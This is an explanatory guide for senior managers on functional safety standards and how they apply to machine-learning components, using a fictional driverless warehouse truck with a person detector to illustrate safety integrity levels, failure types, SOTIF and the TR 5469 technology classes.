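# Assuring machine learning in safety-critical products: functional safety for senior managers

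## What is functional safety, and what counts as a correct response?

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems working correctly in response to their inputs. This definition follows *functional safety* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international electrical standards. For example, a sensor in the windings of an electric motor provides functional safety if it cuts the power before the motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation also protects people from overheating, but Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* excludes it because it does not respond to anything.

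The main international standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), first published in 1998. It originated in the process industries, and Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, calls it probably the most widely accepted generic standard on the subject. Industry committees have written their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61513 for nuclear power. Typical safety-related systems include emergency shut-downs, railway signals, crane load indicators and the interlocks that stop a machine when someone opens its guard.

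### Equipment, hazards and risk

The example here is a fictional driverless industrial truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. A trained detector, software that learned from example pictures what people look like, examines each image from the truck's forward-facing camera. When it reports a person in the truck's path, a controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes. All numbers for the truck are illustrative.

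Some words engineers would use about this truck have narrower meanings than in everyday speech. The definitions here come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety. Harm is injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving truck. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, such as the truck running on towards someone who has stepped into the aisle. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so engineers can call a machine safe while some risk remains.

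The documents differ on how to judge what risk is tolerable. IEC 61508, in the definitions Fowler reproduces, bases the judgement on the current values of society, while TR 5469 bases it on the current state of the art. A manager who relies on the TR 5469 wording should expect the tolerable level of risk to fall as the technology improves.

The equipment under control is the machine or process that creates the hazard. Fowler argues that even the flow of traffic along a road would qualify, and in the warehouse somebody has to decide whether the equipment is one truck or the movement of the whole fleet. The ordinary control system steers the truck and sets its speed. A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for a specific hazardous event. For the truck, that action is to stop before reaching a person in the path. A safe state is a condition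 of the equipment in which the risk is tolerable, which for the truck is a standstill. Other products, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot reach a safe state simply by stopping.

Engineers reduce risk in three steps, in order of priority. They start with inherently safe design, such as a slower truck or a route that never crosses a walkway. Next, they add guards and protective devices. Last, they give users information, such as warning signs or instructions to staff. Functional safety belongs to the second step, and TR 5469 offers no method for using AI in the other two. Because design comes first, if the warehouse could remove the hazard by moving its walkways, a developer seeking approval for a detector ought to be able to explain why the warehouse has not done so.

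### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn relay contact. Nobody can predict which unit will fail or when, but with enough units in service, engineers can estimate the failure rate. They can reduce the effective rate with better parts or a duplicate channel.

A systematic failure has a fixed cause in design, manufacture or procedure, and stops only when someone changes that cause. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, which reproduces the wording of an ISO technical report, distinguishes systematic from random failures by probability, because a systematic failure is certain once the right conditions occur. Duplication helps much less against systematic failures, since two cameras feeding two copies of the same faulty program will fail together.

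IEC 61508 treats every software failure as systematic, since software does not wear out. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics still has a place in judging software. A program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time, but if the inputs arrive at random, so do the failures. Likewise, if the truck's detector misses a crouching person in one image, it will miss them again in an identical image, but how often the truck encounters such a scene is partly a matter of chance. A trained detector can also miss someone when its hardware and code have no fault. Engineers call this a performance insufficiency.

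Designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures. According to an IEC overview (2022), complex and programmable systems forced them to pay much more attention to systematic failures, which is why safety integrity levels were invented.

### Safety integrity levels

Safety integrity is the probability that a safety-related system performs its safety function under all the stated conditions, within a stated period of time. IEC 61508 divides it into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has a numerical target, whose form depends on how often the function has to act. An emergency shut-down in a chemical plant may not be needed for years, so the relevant figure is the probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts frequently or continuously, the relevant figure is the number of dangerous failures per hour. Fowler takes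 the failure figures below from the standard, and the last column comes from IEC's overview.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: average dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
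| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | over 10, up to 100 |

Suppose that a process with no protection would kill someone about once in 10 years. A safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 would stretch that to about once in 800 years, and a factor of 80 lies in the SIL 1 band. (The example is IEC's own. One label on the slide says SIL 2, which contradicts the table beside it.)

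Analog Devices' *hazardous event rate* notes that the two failure columns agree when the function has to act about once in 10,000 hours, or roughly once a year. At that rate, a function that fails on one demand in ten fails once in 100,000 hours, and both failure figures mark the upper edge of SIL 1. The truck meets people many times in a shift, so its stopping function belongs in the high-demand column. A separate calculation determines which figure it must reach. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper edge of SIL 2, a single machine running day and night would produce a hazardous event roughly once in a hundred years, and a hundred such machines would produce about one a year between them.

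There is no SIL 0. At the top of the scale, the IEC accepts no claim that a single safety-related system will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 demands, or once in a billion hours. It considers these the lowest rates that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

Little of the work behind a SIL involves calculating a failure rate. IEC concedes that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures. It therefore allows developers who have met all the requirements of the standard for a given level to claim that their safety function achieves the target figure. The requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults are based on industrial experience and judgement, and they become more rigorous as the level rises. A SIL 3 claim for a piece of software therefore means that the developers worked in the way that experienced engineers associate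 with the target failure rate, not that anyone has measured that rate.

The hardware must also meet requirements beyond the calculation. The engineering company ABB reminds customers in a brochure that they must consider architectural constraints, which govern matters such as redundancy, and systematic capability, which is the confidence that an element's design and development are good enough for the level. IEC 61508 also sets minimum degrees of independence for the people who assess the result.

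A SIL applies to a safety function, not to an individual component. A supplier that advertises a "SIL 3 camera" can mean at most that the camera is capable of supporting a safety function up to SIL 3. Whether the truck's stopping function reaches any SIL depends on the camera, detector, controller and brakes together. Carmakers use an equivalent scale of automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers of aircraft software use design assurance levels (DAL) from E to A, with A the strictest.

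### The safety lifecycle

Because systematic failures come from people's decisions, IEC 61508 sets requirements for the whole sequence of decisions, from the first idea to the scrapping of the equipment. In support of this approach, IEC's overview cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The study traced the primary cause to the specification in 44% of cases, design and implementation in 15%, installation and commissioning in 6%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and changes after commissioning in 20%. With 34 incidents, 44% is only 15 cases, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, nearly two-thirds of the failures were present before the systems entered service, including errors in specification that more reliable hardware could not have corrected.

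The lifecycle in the IEC standard has sixteen phases. In the first two, concept and scope, the developers collect facts about the equipment and its surroundings and decide what the analysis will cover. For the truck, these facts would include its speed and loads, the width of the aisles, the lighting, and who walks where and when.

The next step is hazard and risk analysis. Fowler stresses that this analysis examines the equipment and its ordinary controls, before the safety function is considered. In the warehouse, the analysts would ask how the truck could harm people if it had no person detection at all. Fowler complains that parts of the transport sector skip this step and go straight to the reliability of the protective system, so they cannot tell whether a perfectly reliable system would reduce the risk enough.

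The developers then write the overall safety requirements, with one overall safety function for each hazardous event. They state what must happen and how much risk reduction it must deliver, without choosing a technology. Fowler's example is a busy road, where the requirement is to keep pedestrians and moving traffic apart in time or in space. Traffic lights or a footbridge would meet it. The warehouse has a similar choice between a detector with brakes and a fenced walkway. The developers make that choice in the next phase, allocation, where they may also divide the job between several measures.

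Fowler explains that if the developers claim a function of the truck's normal control system will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, they must treat that control system as safety-related and apply the standard to it. They cannot claim that the steering software is very reliable and also exempt it from scrutiny.

Before anyone builds anything, three planning phases cover operation and maintenance, safety validation, and installation. The developers then write the detailed safety requirements for the protective system, including its response times and its behaviour when a part fails, and build it. Within this stage, hardware and software each have their own more detailed lifecycle. Work on any other measures, such as fences, happens in parallel.

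Safety validation follows installation and commissioning. It checks the finished installation against the overall safety requirements, such as whether this truck stops for people in this warehouse. Operation, maintenance and repair then take up most of the product's life. For any modification, the developers return to the earliest phase that it affects, whether the change is a faster truck, a new lens or a retrained detector. The last phase is decommissioning or disposal, when somebody has to check that removing the equipment does not remove a protection that other people still depend on. Throughout, the developers verify that the output of each phase satisfies the requirements that went into it.

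### The trained detector

Unlike the rest of the truck, the detector learned its behaviour from data. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), contrasts the conventional top-down lifecycle with AI's reliance on data from the field of application. In training, developers supply thousands of images in which somebody has marked every person, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the marks. The resulting numbers, together with the structure that uses them, are the model. Developers keep other marked images out of training as test data, so that they can count the model's mistakes on pictures it has not processed before. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs, which happens many times a second on the truck. The truck's model does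 not keep learning in use. Nobody has written a rule for recognising a person, and if the training images lack an important case, such as people kneeling, the model may well be wrong about it.

### A correct response from the truck

For the truck, a correct response means the right output, in time, for every input within the operating domain.

The right output is a stop command when a person is in the path and no stop command when the path is clear. A truck that brakes hard for shadows may shed its load or surprise the person walking behind it. Fowler counts such spurious operation as a new source of risk that the safety function itself introduces.

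The time available to detect a person depends on the truck's speed, its braking and its distance from them. If the truck travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop once the brakes engage. If the camera, detector and controller together take half a second, the truck travels another metre before braking, so it needs 3 metres in total. If someone is standing 5 metres ahead, that leaves a margin of 2 metres, or one second of travel. If the detector recognises the person more than a second late, the truck will hit them even though the detection is correct.

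The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is specified to work. The developers might specify indoor aisles with dry floors, a minimum level of light, a top speed of 2 metres per second, and people who may be standing, walking, crouching or carrying boxes. "Every input" then covers any combination of these conditions. A detector that never finds a crouching person does not meet the requirement, even if its average score is excellent. No real system will always be correct, and the SIL limits how often it may be wrong.

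Some people will be beyond the help of even a faultless system. If someone steps out from behind a rack 1 metre ahead, the truck cannot stop in time however well the detector performs. Fowler captures this by starting from the maximum risk reduction that a safety function could deliver if it never failed, and then subtracting what failures take away:

actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − risk from spurious operation − risk from failure to operate

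The maximum risk reduction depends on what the function does and how well it does it, so a developer who reports only failure rates has left it out. Fowler objects that promoters of self-driving cars count the accidents that human drivers cause but leave out the far larger number that drivers prevent. Similarly, a warehouse that replaces a manned truck with a driverless one loses a driver who noticed people, and the detector has to make up for that loss before it reduces any risk.

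IEC's overview gives the example of a conventional safety function in which a valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. That requirement also specifies an output, a time and a condition. The condition is a single number, so a test engineer can raise the pressure to 2.6 bar and check whether the valve opens in time. The truck's condition is that a person is in its path, but its input is a camera image, and no pixel value marks the point at which an image begins to contain a person.

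## Why do ordinary software safety methods not fit a trained model?

The truck's brake controller is ordinary software, and its developers can justify their trust in it one requirement at a time. Suppose the controller must command the brakes within 50 milliseconds of receiving a report of a person. The developers assign this requirement to a component in the design, a programmer writes a few lines of code for that component, and a test engineer sends it a simulated report and times the command. Engineers call the links between requirement, design, code and test traceability. They follow the links forward to check that every requirement has code and a test, and backward to check that every piece of code serves a requirement.

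Reviewers can also read the code. If the truck failed to brake once, an investigator could trace the failure to the instruction responsible. The Bureau of Indian Standards explains in its edition of TR 5469 that this is possible because engineers use a logical process to put their intentions into conventional software.

According to a draft amendment to the railway software standard *Railway Applications*, circulated by the European standards body CENELEC in April 2026, much of the confidence in railway software comes from checking each step as developers break requirements down into components. Developers do not break requirements down this way when they use machine learning. The truck's developers can trace the hazard as far as a requirement to report every person in the path. Below that requirement is the trained model, a file of perhaps several million numbers, and a reviewer will not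 be able to find the ones used to detect crouching people.

### Five problems with checking a trained model

TR 5469 lists five problems with verifying and validating models learned from data. The most basic is that no detailed specification exists beforehand. Instead, developers choose the training images and a loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. If an assessor asks which requirement covers a worker in a wheelchair, the developers can at most point to training images of wheelchair users.

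Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that a training set cannot replace a specification because it is always incomplete. Training does not verify the model either, because the algorithm adjusts the model until it fits those same examples. They also doubt that anyone could write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, because people define such categories partly by example. They think developers can still write partial specifications, such as a rule that pedestrians are under 9 feet tall, which would filter out some false detections.

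The second problem is that developers cannot isolate one behaviour of the model from the others. In conventional software, they give each hazard its own protective measure and usually design the measures so that they can test each one separately. The truck might have a speed limiter for corners and an interlock that stops it when someone lifts its cover. But if trials show that the detector misses crouching people, the developers might retrain it with 2,000 more pictures of crouching people, which changes numbers throughout the model. The new version may find more crouching people but miss more people carrying boxes, so the developers have to test it again on all kinds of people. Salay and colleagues add that training can produce a different model even from the same pictures, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

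Test coverage is also harder to achieve. Conventional testers base some tests on the structure of the problem and others on the structure of the program, and the two roughly correspond. If the controller has a rule for speeds above 2 metres per second, the code has a branch for it, and tests at 1.9 and 2.1 exercise both sides. The detector is a neural network, a model that passes the image through layers of simple arithmetic, and it has no branch for crouching people. IEC 61508 lists tests that execute every statement and branch of a program, but in a typical network one picture of an empty aisle may execute nearly all of the code, because the program does the same arithmetic for every picture. Full code coverage is therefore very weak evidence that the tests cover the situations the detector will meet in the warehouse.

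The fourth problem is that the detector's mistakes are hard to predict. It gives the same answer to the same image every time, but its mistakes may look random to someone watching the truck. It may detect a person in one frame and miss them in the next because a shadow has moved. TR 5469 notes that changes too small for a person to notice can greatly alter a model's output. Attackers can craft such changes, but sensor noise or a hardware fault may have a similar effect. An engineer can work out how the brake controller will behave at 1.5 metres per second from how it behaves at 1 and 2, but the detector may fail on an image even after succeeding on two similar ones.

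Finally, conditions can change after the model is trained. In data drift, the inputs change, perhaps because the warehouse replaces its lamps or staff start wearing winter coats. In concept drift, the right answer changes although the input looks the same. Suppose the developers had trained the detector to report only people close enough to need an immediate stop. At 2 metres per second the truck needs 3 metres to stop, so the model would not yet need to report someone 5 metres away. If the warehouse raises the speed to 3 metres per second, the truck needs 6 metres, and the model should report the person in the same image. Retraining may correct either kind of drift, but it produces a new model with the other four problems.

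### Three ways to miss the same person

Consider three trucks that each fail to brake for a person crouching beside a pallet.

In the first truck, a stray particle flips one binary digit in the memory that holds the model. Engineers treat this as a random hardware failure because they can estimate how often it happens, even though the memory may suffer no lasting damage. TR 5469 cites research in which neural networks were fairly insensitive to such errors, so most flips would probably not make the model miss anyone. In the second truck, a programmer's mistake in the code that prepares the images cuts off the bottom of each one. This is a systematic failure, and a reviewer could find the faulty line.

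In the third truck, the memory is intact and the code does what its developers intended. The model gives the crouching person a score of 0.31, but the truck brakes only for scores above 0.5. This is a performance insufficiency, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developers could lower the threshold, but the truck would then stop more often for shadows and boxes.

| | Bit flip | Coding error | Performance insufficiency |
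|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the design | A stored digit changes | The code does not do what the design requires | None |
| Result if the same image recurs | Correct once the memory is restored | Wrong | Wrong |
| Typical remedy | Error-correcting memory | Correct the code and test again | Retrain, add another sensor or narrow the operating domain |

A manager who receives a certificate for the detector's computer should ask which of these columns it covers. Evidence about the processor and its memory covers the bit flip, and evidence about the code covers the programming mistake. A supplier could provide complete evidence of both kinds for a detector that regularly misses crouching people.

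### The car industry's response

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour. This definition rests on the assumption that a car is safe if it works as intended. It is narrower than the definition used for the truck, which counts any failure to respond correctly to a person. ISO 26262 does not cover a car that fails to detect a pedestrian without malfunctioning, so the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote a companion standard, ISO 21448.

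ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault as ISO 26262 defines the term. Engineers usually call this subject SOTIF. ISO notes that the causes of these hazards are particularly relevant to machine learning. It concedes that they could be called systematic faults, but argues that they need different measures.

The standard divides the causes into two kinds. If the truck's developers had not listed crouching among the postures to detect, that would be an insufficiency of specification. They did list it, so a detector that still misses crouching people has a performance insufficiency. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing such errors in automated driving, gives a similar example of an object detector that finds too few obstacles.

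An insufficiency causes harm only in certain circumstances. ISO calls the circumstances that set it off "triggering conditions", and gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. For the truck, the triggering condition might be a crouching person in dark overalls at the dim end of an aisle. Describing this condition is more useful to an engineer than giving an average error rate, because testers can recreate it and a warehouse may be able to prevent it, perhaps with a brighter lamp.

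SOTIF analysis sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how scenarios move between these groups under a 2019 specification, which the standard later replaced. An unknown hazardous scenario becomes known when developers identify the hazard, and then safe when they reduce the risk. At the warehouse, a trial run might reveal the problem at the dim end of the aisle. The developers could then retrain the detector, improve the lighting or keep the truck out of that aisle, and repeat the trial to check the remedy.

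The unknown scenarios are harder to deal with. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but can only show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. If a month of trials turns up nothing new, there may be few unknown scenarios left, or the testers may have kept to the same well-lit aisles. ISO 21448 gives developers a disciplined way to search for these scenarios, but they still have to judge when they have searched enough.

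The standard applies to road vehicles, so the makers of the warehouse truck could use its method but not claim it was written for them. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025.

### How much of the old toolkit carries over?

Salay and colleagues tried to count the techniques in ISO 26262 that still apply to machine learning. Part 6 of the standard, as it stood in 2017, specified 75 software development techniques, 34 for individual software units and the rest for the architecture that connects them. The researchers assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside units and program the architecture conventionally. They then judged whether each unit-level technique applied directly, needed adapting or did not apply.

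About 40% of the 34 unit-level techniques did not apply. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model. A walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together, would need adapting. Testing at the boundaries of the input range applied directly, because it does not depend on what is inside the unit. Fault injection also applied, because testers can break links in a network or change its numbers at random.

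Many of the techniques that ISO 26262 most strongly recommended did carry over to trained models, but mostly at the lower integrity levels, where less is at stake. One analysis suggested that part of the gap came from the standard's bias towards languages such as C. It proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique, so that reviewers could look for another way to achieve, for example, the clarity that the rule about variable names provides.

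*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) extended the analysis to 83 methods and separated two obstacles: a missing specification and a model that people cannot interpret. It gave strongly recommended methods double weight and averaged the results over the four automotive integrity levels.

| Obstacle | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
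|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

The truck's detector faces both obstacles at once, and the paper gives no figure for that case. The combined result cannot be better than the worse figure in each column, which leaves at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods. These percentages depend on the authors' judgement of each method, describe an old edition of one standard, and don't measure how many faults each method finds. Still, they suggest that better tools for explaining models would mainly help reviewers, while testers would gain more from a better specification.

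Since then, researchers and standards bodies have mostly added new methods alongside the old ones. ISO issued its first specification on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) in 2019 and replaced it with a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for a machine-learning component in a pedestrian emergency braking system. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues describe AMLAS, a framework for building such an argument through each stage of a model's development. They still write that conventional functional safety standards have traditionally failed to address the distinctive features of machine learning.

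An annex to TR 5469 reviews the software techniques in IEC 61508, much as the 2017 analysis did. It finds that most apply, including black-box and performance tests, but calls coding standards "very difficult" to apply to the models themselves and says formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI system. The annex deals with AI elements that can already comply with existing standards, so it is probably too optimistic a guide to the truck's detector.

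### What developers can still build conventionally

Most of the equipment around the model is ordinary engineering, so a supplier cannot use the novelty of machine learning to excuse poor code. The truck's processor can fail like any other, and the program that loads the numbers, multiplies them and passes on the result is conventional code with a precise specification. Under TR 5469, existing functional safety methods are often enough for this code and for the software that converts the trained model into a form the truck can run. Under the railway draft, if the function has a SIL, the software of the model and of the training algorithm would also need to meet the relevant requirements of the railway standard.

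Salay and colleagues also point out that a faulty model, like other faulty components, fails by giving a wrong output for some input. Safety engineers already know how to analyse the effects of such a failure, even without understanding why the model was wrong.

Some learned models are simple enough for people to check completely. For example, the truck might estimate its braking distance by multiplying the square of its speed by one number and adding another for its load. Even if an algorithm found both numbers from test runs, an engineer can compare them with the physics of braking and calculate the result for every permitted speed and load. TR 5469 allows developers to follow the existing safety lifecycle once they have analysed and verified a learned model in this way.

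This option becomes harder to use as the task grows. TR 5469 warns that even decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions and are considered easy to inspect, soon become too complex to understand in real applications. Developers can use tools to simplify them, but a model that is easier to explain may also make worse decisions. A detector small enough for a reviewer to read in full would probably miss too many people in camera images to be useful on the truck.

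## Do the safety standards allow machine learning?

IEC 61508 does not forbid machine learning, but the current edition dates from 2010 and offers the truck's developers very little help with it. Later documents sort AI technologies by how well existing safety methods fit them. These documents offer no route to approval for the most difficult technologies, and the truck's detector is close to that group.

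### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

Part 3 of IEC 61508 sets the requirements for software. Tables in its Annex A grade each technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. Table A.2, on software architecture, grades "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at SILs 2 to 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a short guide from the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports the same grades and gives excessive complexity as one of the main objections to AI.

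"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Under Annex A, developers who still want to use the technique should explain their reasons during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. If the truck's stopping function needs SIL 2, its developers would have to explain why a conventional sensor is not enough and what will replace the reviews and tests that do not work on a trained model. Safety planning comes before construction, so if a manager first sees this explanation at the final assessment, the developers have left it too late.

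The row is narrower than many people assume because it covers only "fault correction", which Part 7 of the standard describes as software that forecasts and corrects faults in a running system. The truck's detector does neither, so its developers could argue that the row does not apply to it. They would gain little, because the rest of Part 3 would still apply, including its requirements for a detailed software specification. Those requirements pose the same difficulty at SIL 1, where the row makes no recommendation for or against the technique.

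### Technology classes

TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not address AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It offers an example classification scheme to fill the gap. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements, so a supplier cannot meaningfully advertise a product as "TR 5469 compliant".

The scheme grades an AI technology by how well existing safety methods fit it, and separately by how directly it affects a safety function. To find the technology class, the developers first list the properties the technology needs in this application. For the detector, these might include steady performance as the light changes and enough transparency for somebody to investigate a mistake. The developers then look for methods to achieve those properties.

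A technology belongs to class I if existing functional safety standards supply all the methods it needs. The formula for the truck's braking distance, with its two learned numbers, would be in class I. In class II, existing standards supply only some of the methods, but the developers can identify others that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, existing standards are not enough, and no known methods would make up the difference.

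One component can contain elements of different classes. TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network that runs on libraries written in C++. The libraries are in class I because engineers can review them in the ordinary way, while the deep learning model is more likely to be in class II or III.

The border between classes II and III depends on which methods exist and on who judges them. Two suppliers could put the same detector in different classes because one has more faith in its testing. An unchanged model could also move from class III to class II because researchers found a better way to test it. A manager whose supplier claims class II should therefore ask for the list of additional methods and the evidence that they work on this kind of model.

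### Usage levels and the combined table

The usage level runs from A1, where machine learning affects a safety function most directly, to D, where it has no effect on one. The examples in the last column apply the definitions to the truck.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | A detector that triggers the brakes |
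| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system but cannot make the function's decisions | A model that warns technicians about a dirty lens |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes part of the brake controller |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | A tool that helps to write a brake temperature display |
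| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often the truck meets people |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the design keeps them apart | A label reader on an isolated computer |

Applying the levels takes some judgement. TR 5469 warns that the assessment of a diagnostic model at level A2 can change with the model's importance. If the warning about the dirty lens is the only protection against a blind camera, it deserves much closer scrutiny than if it were one of several checks.

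The developers then combine the two grades.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply those concepts plus additional requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate set of properties and methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Same | Same |

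The table applies to levels A1 to C only if the model finishes learning during development. At level D, the model may continue to learn in use. The table contains no SILs, so a supplier who establishes that a detector is class II at level A1 knows what kind of work remains but still has to show that the stopping function meets its target.

### Three uses on the truck

The person detector belongs at level A1 because its output triggers the brakes without anyone's approval. Its developers can defend putting the model in class II if they keep to the narrow operating domain they specified and name the extra methods they will use for the data, the tests and the monitoring. If they wanted it to find anyone, in any clothing and any weather, an assessor might reasonably put it in class III. The table does not cover a detector that keeps learning from each day's images.

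The route planner belongs at level C. TR 5469 gives the example of an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often the safety function has to act. If the truck meets 5 people an hour and fails to respond in one encounter in 10 million, it fails once in 2 million hours, a rate in the SIL 2 band. If a planning error sends the truck past the canteen, where it meets 20 people an hour, it fails once in 500,000 hours, which is in the lower SIL 1 band. Level C suits techniques whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk, so the planner would no longer fit there if the hazard analysis relied on it to avoid the canteen.

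The label reader identifies pallets for the stock records. It runs on its own computer, with no connection to the brakes or the steering, so it belongs at level D and its developers may use any class of technology. If someone later uses its output to choose the truck's speed, the label reader no longer belongs at level D.

The truck's developers can change the usage level by changing the design. If a conventional laser scanner triggered the emergency stop and the camera detector only slowed the truck earlier, the detector could move from A1 to C. The developers would then have to prove much less about the same model.

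### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition uses these technology classes, but IEC had not yet published it in mid-November 2026. The final text of Part 3 entered the approval stage on 1 June, according to IEC's schedule. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026), as did voting on Part 3. IEC's entries for the two parts gave no result and still listed both as in development. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates experts to the British committee, forecasts publication in early 2027. That forecast is rough at best, since the same document gives a 2026 date for an earlier vote that took place in 2025.

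The 2025 draft of Part 1, which the British Standards Institution released for public comment as *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, applies to class I software. It applies to class II only together with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not cover class III. According to a note in the draft, safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a computer as SIL 2 even if the detector running on it has no accepted way to achieve any SIL.

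Part 3 is worded differently. Under the scope clause of BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the standard "does apply" to class I and then, as a separate item, to classes II and III. Read literally, this would cover technologies for which TR 5469 found no adequate methods. But the foreword to the draft, which IEC (2025) circulated for a vote from February to May 2025, limits everything on AI to references to outside guidance. Listing class I separately would also be unnecessary if the standard applied equally to all three classes. The most likely explanation is a drafting error, perhaps a missing "not".

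The summaries of changes in the final texts do not settle the question. For Part 1, IEC still says the scope is clarified by software technology class. For Part 3, IEC (2026) lists ten changes, none of which mentions AI. If a supplier argues that Part 3 covers a class III model, a manager should ask for the scope clause of the published edition, because the draft is marked as not for use as a reference.

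One of those ten changes gives Part 3 a separate annex of guidance on "data driven systems". In the IEC draft, the annex covers conventional systems that engineers configure by setting parameters, such as the limits in a control program. It does not cover training a machine learning model, though its name could suggest that to a hurried reader.

### What to rely on until TS 22440 appears

TS 22440, a technical specification from the joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence, is meant to turn the advice in TR 5469 into requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3, the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. National members can still ask for substantial changes at that stage, and more approval steps follow. If IEC publishes its third edition first, developers of class II software will have a standard whose scope depends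 on an unfinished document.

Until then, developers of class I technology can follow IEC 61508 as it stands. Developers of class II technology can apply it to the hardware and conventional code, use TR 5469 to choose additional methods for the model, and agree the whole plan with an assessor before they build anything. Developers of class III technology have no accepted method for levels A1 to C, and the sensible course is to narrow the task or move the model out of the safety function.

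TS 22440 is still a draft, so no supplier can yet meet a contract that requires compliance with it, and any certificate that mentions it can refer only to the draft. IEC states that it does not attest conformity; independent certification bodies do that. A manager should ask which document, edition and parts of the product their certificate covers.

### Cars, railways and other sectors

Several industries have moved ahead of the general standard. Carmakers have had ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, since late 2024. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, before it has the agreement needed for a full standard. *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Embedded Computing Design, describes ISO/PAS 8800 as an extension of ISO 26262. According to the article, carmakers must define the operating domain and show that the vehicle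 enforces it while driving. They must also manage the quality and origin of the training data, and show that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

A European draft amendment of April 2026 would change EN 50716, the standard for railway software. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed formal specifications in November 2025. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, have been drafting a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

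ANSI's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020) gives American machinery makers guidance on using AI in machinery safety and on how safety engineers should communicate with data scientists who know little about the machine. ISO's TS 24971-2 (2026) helps medical device manufacturers apply their risk management standard, ISO 14971, to machine learning. British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators issued a joint paper on AI in September 2024.

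| Sector | Document | Status | What it permits or demands |
|---|---|---|---|
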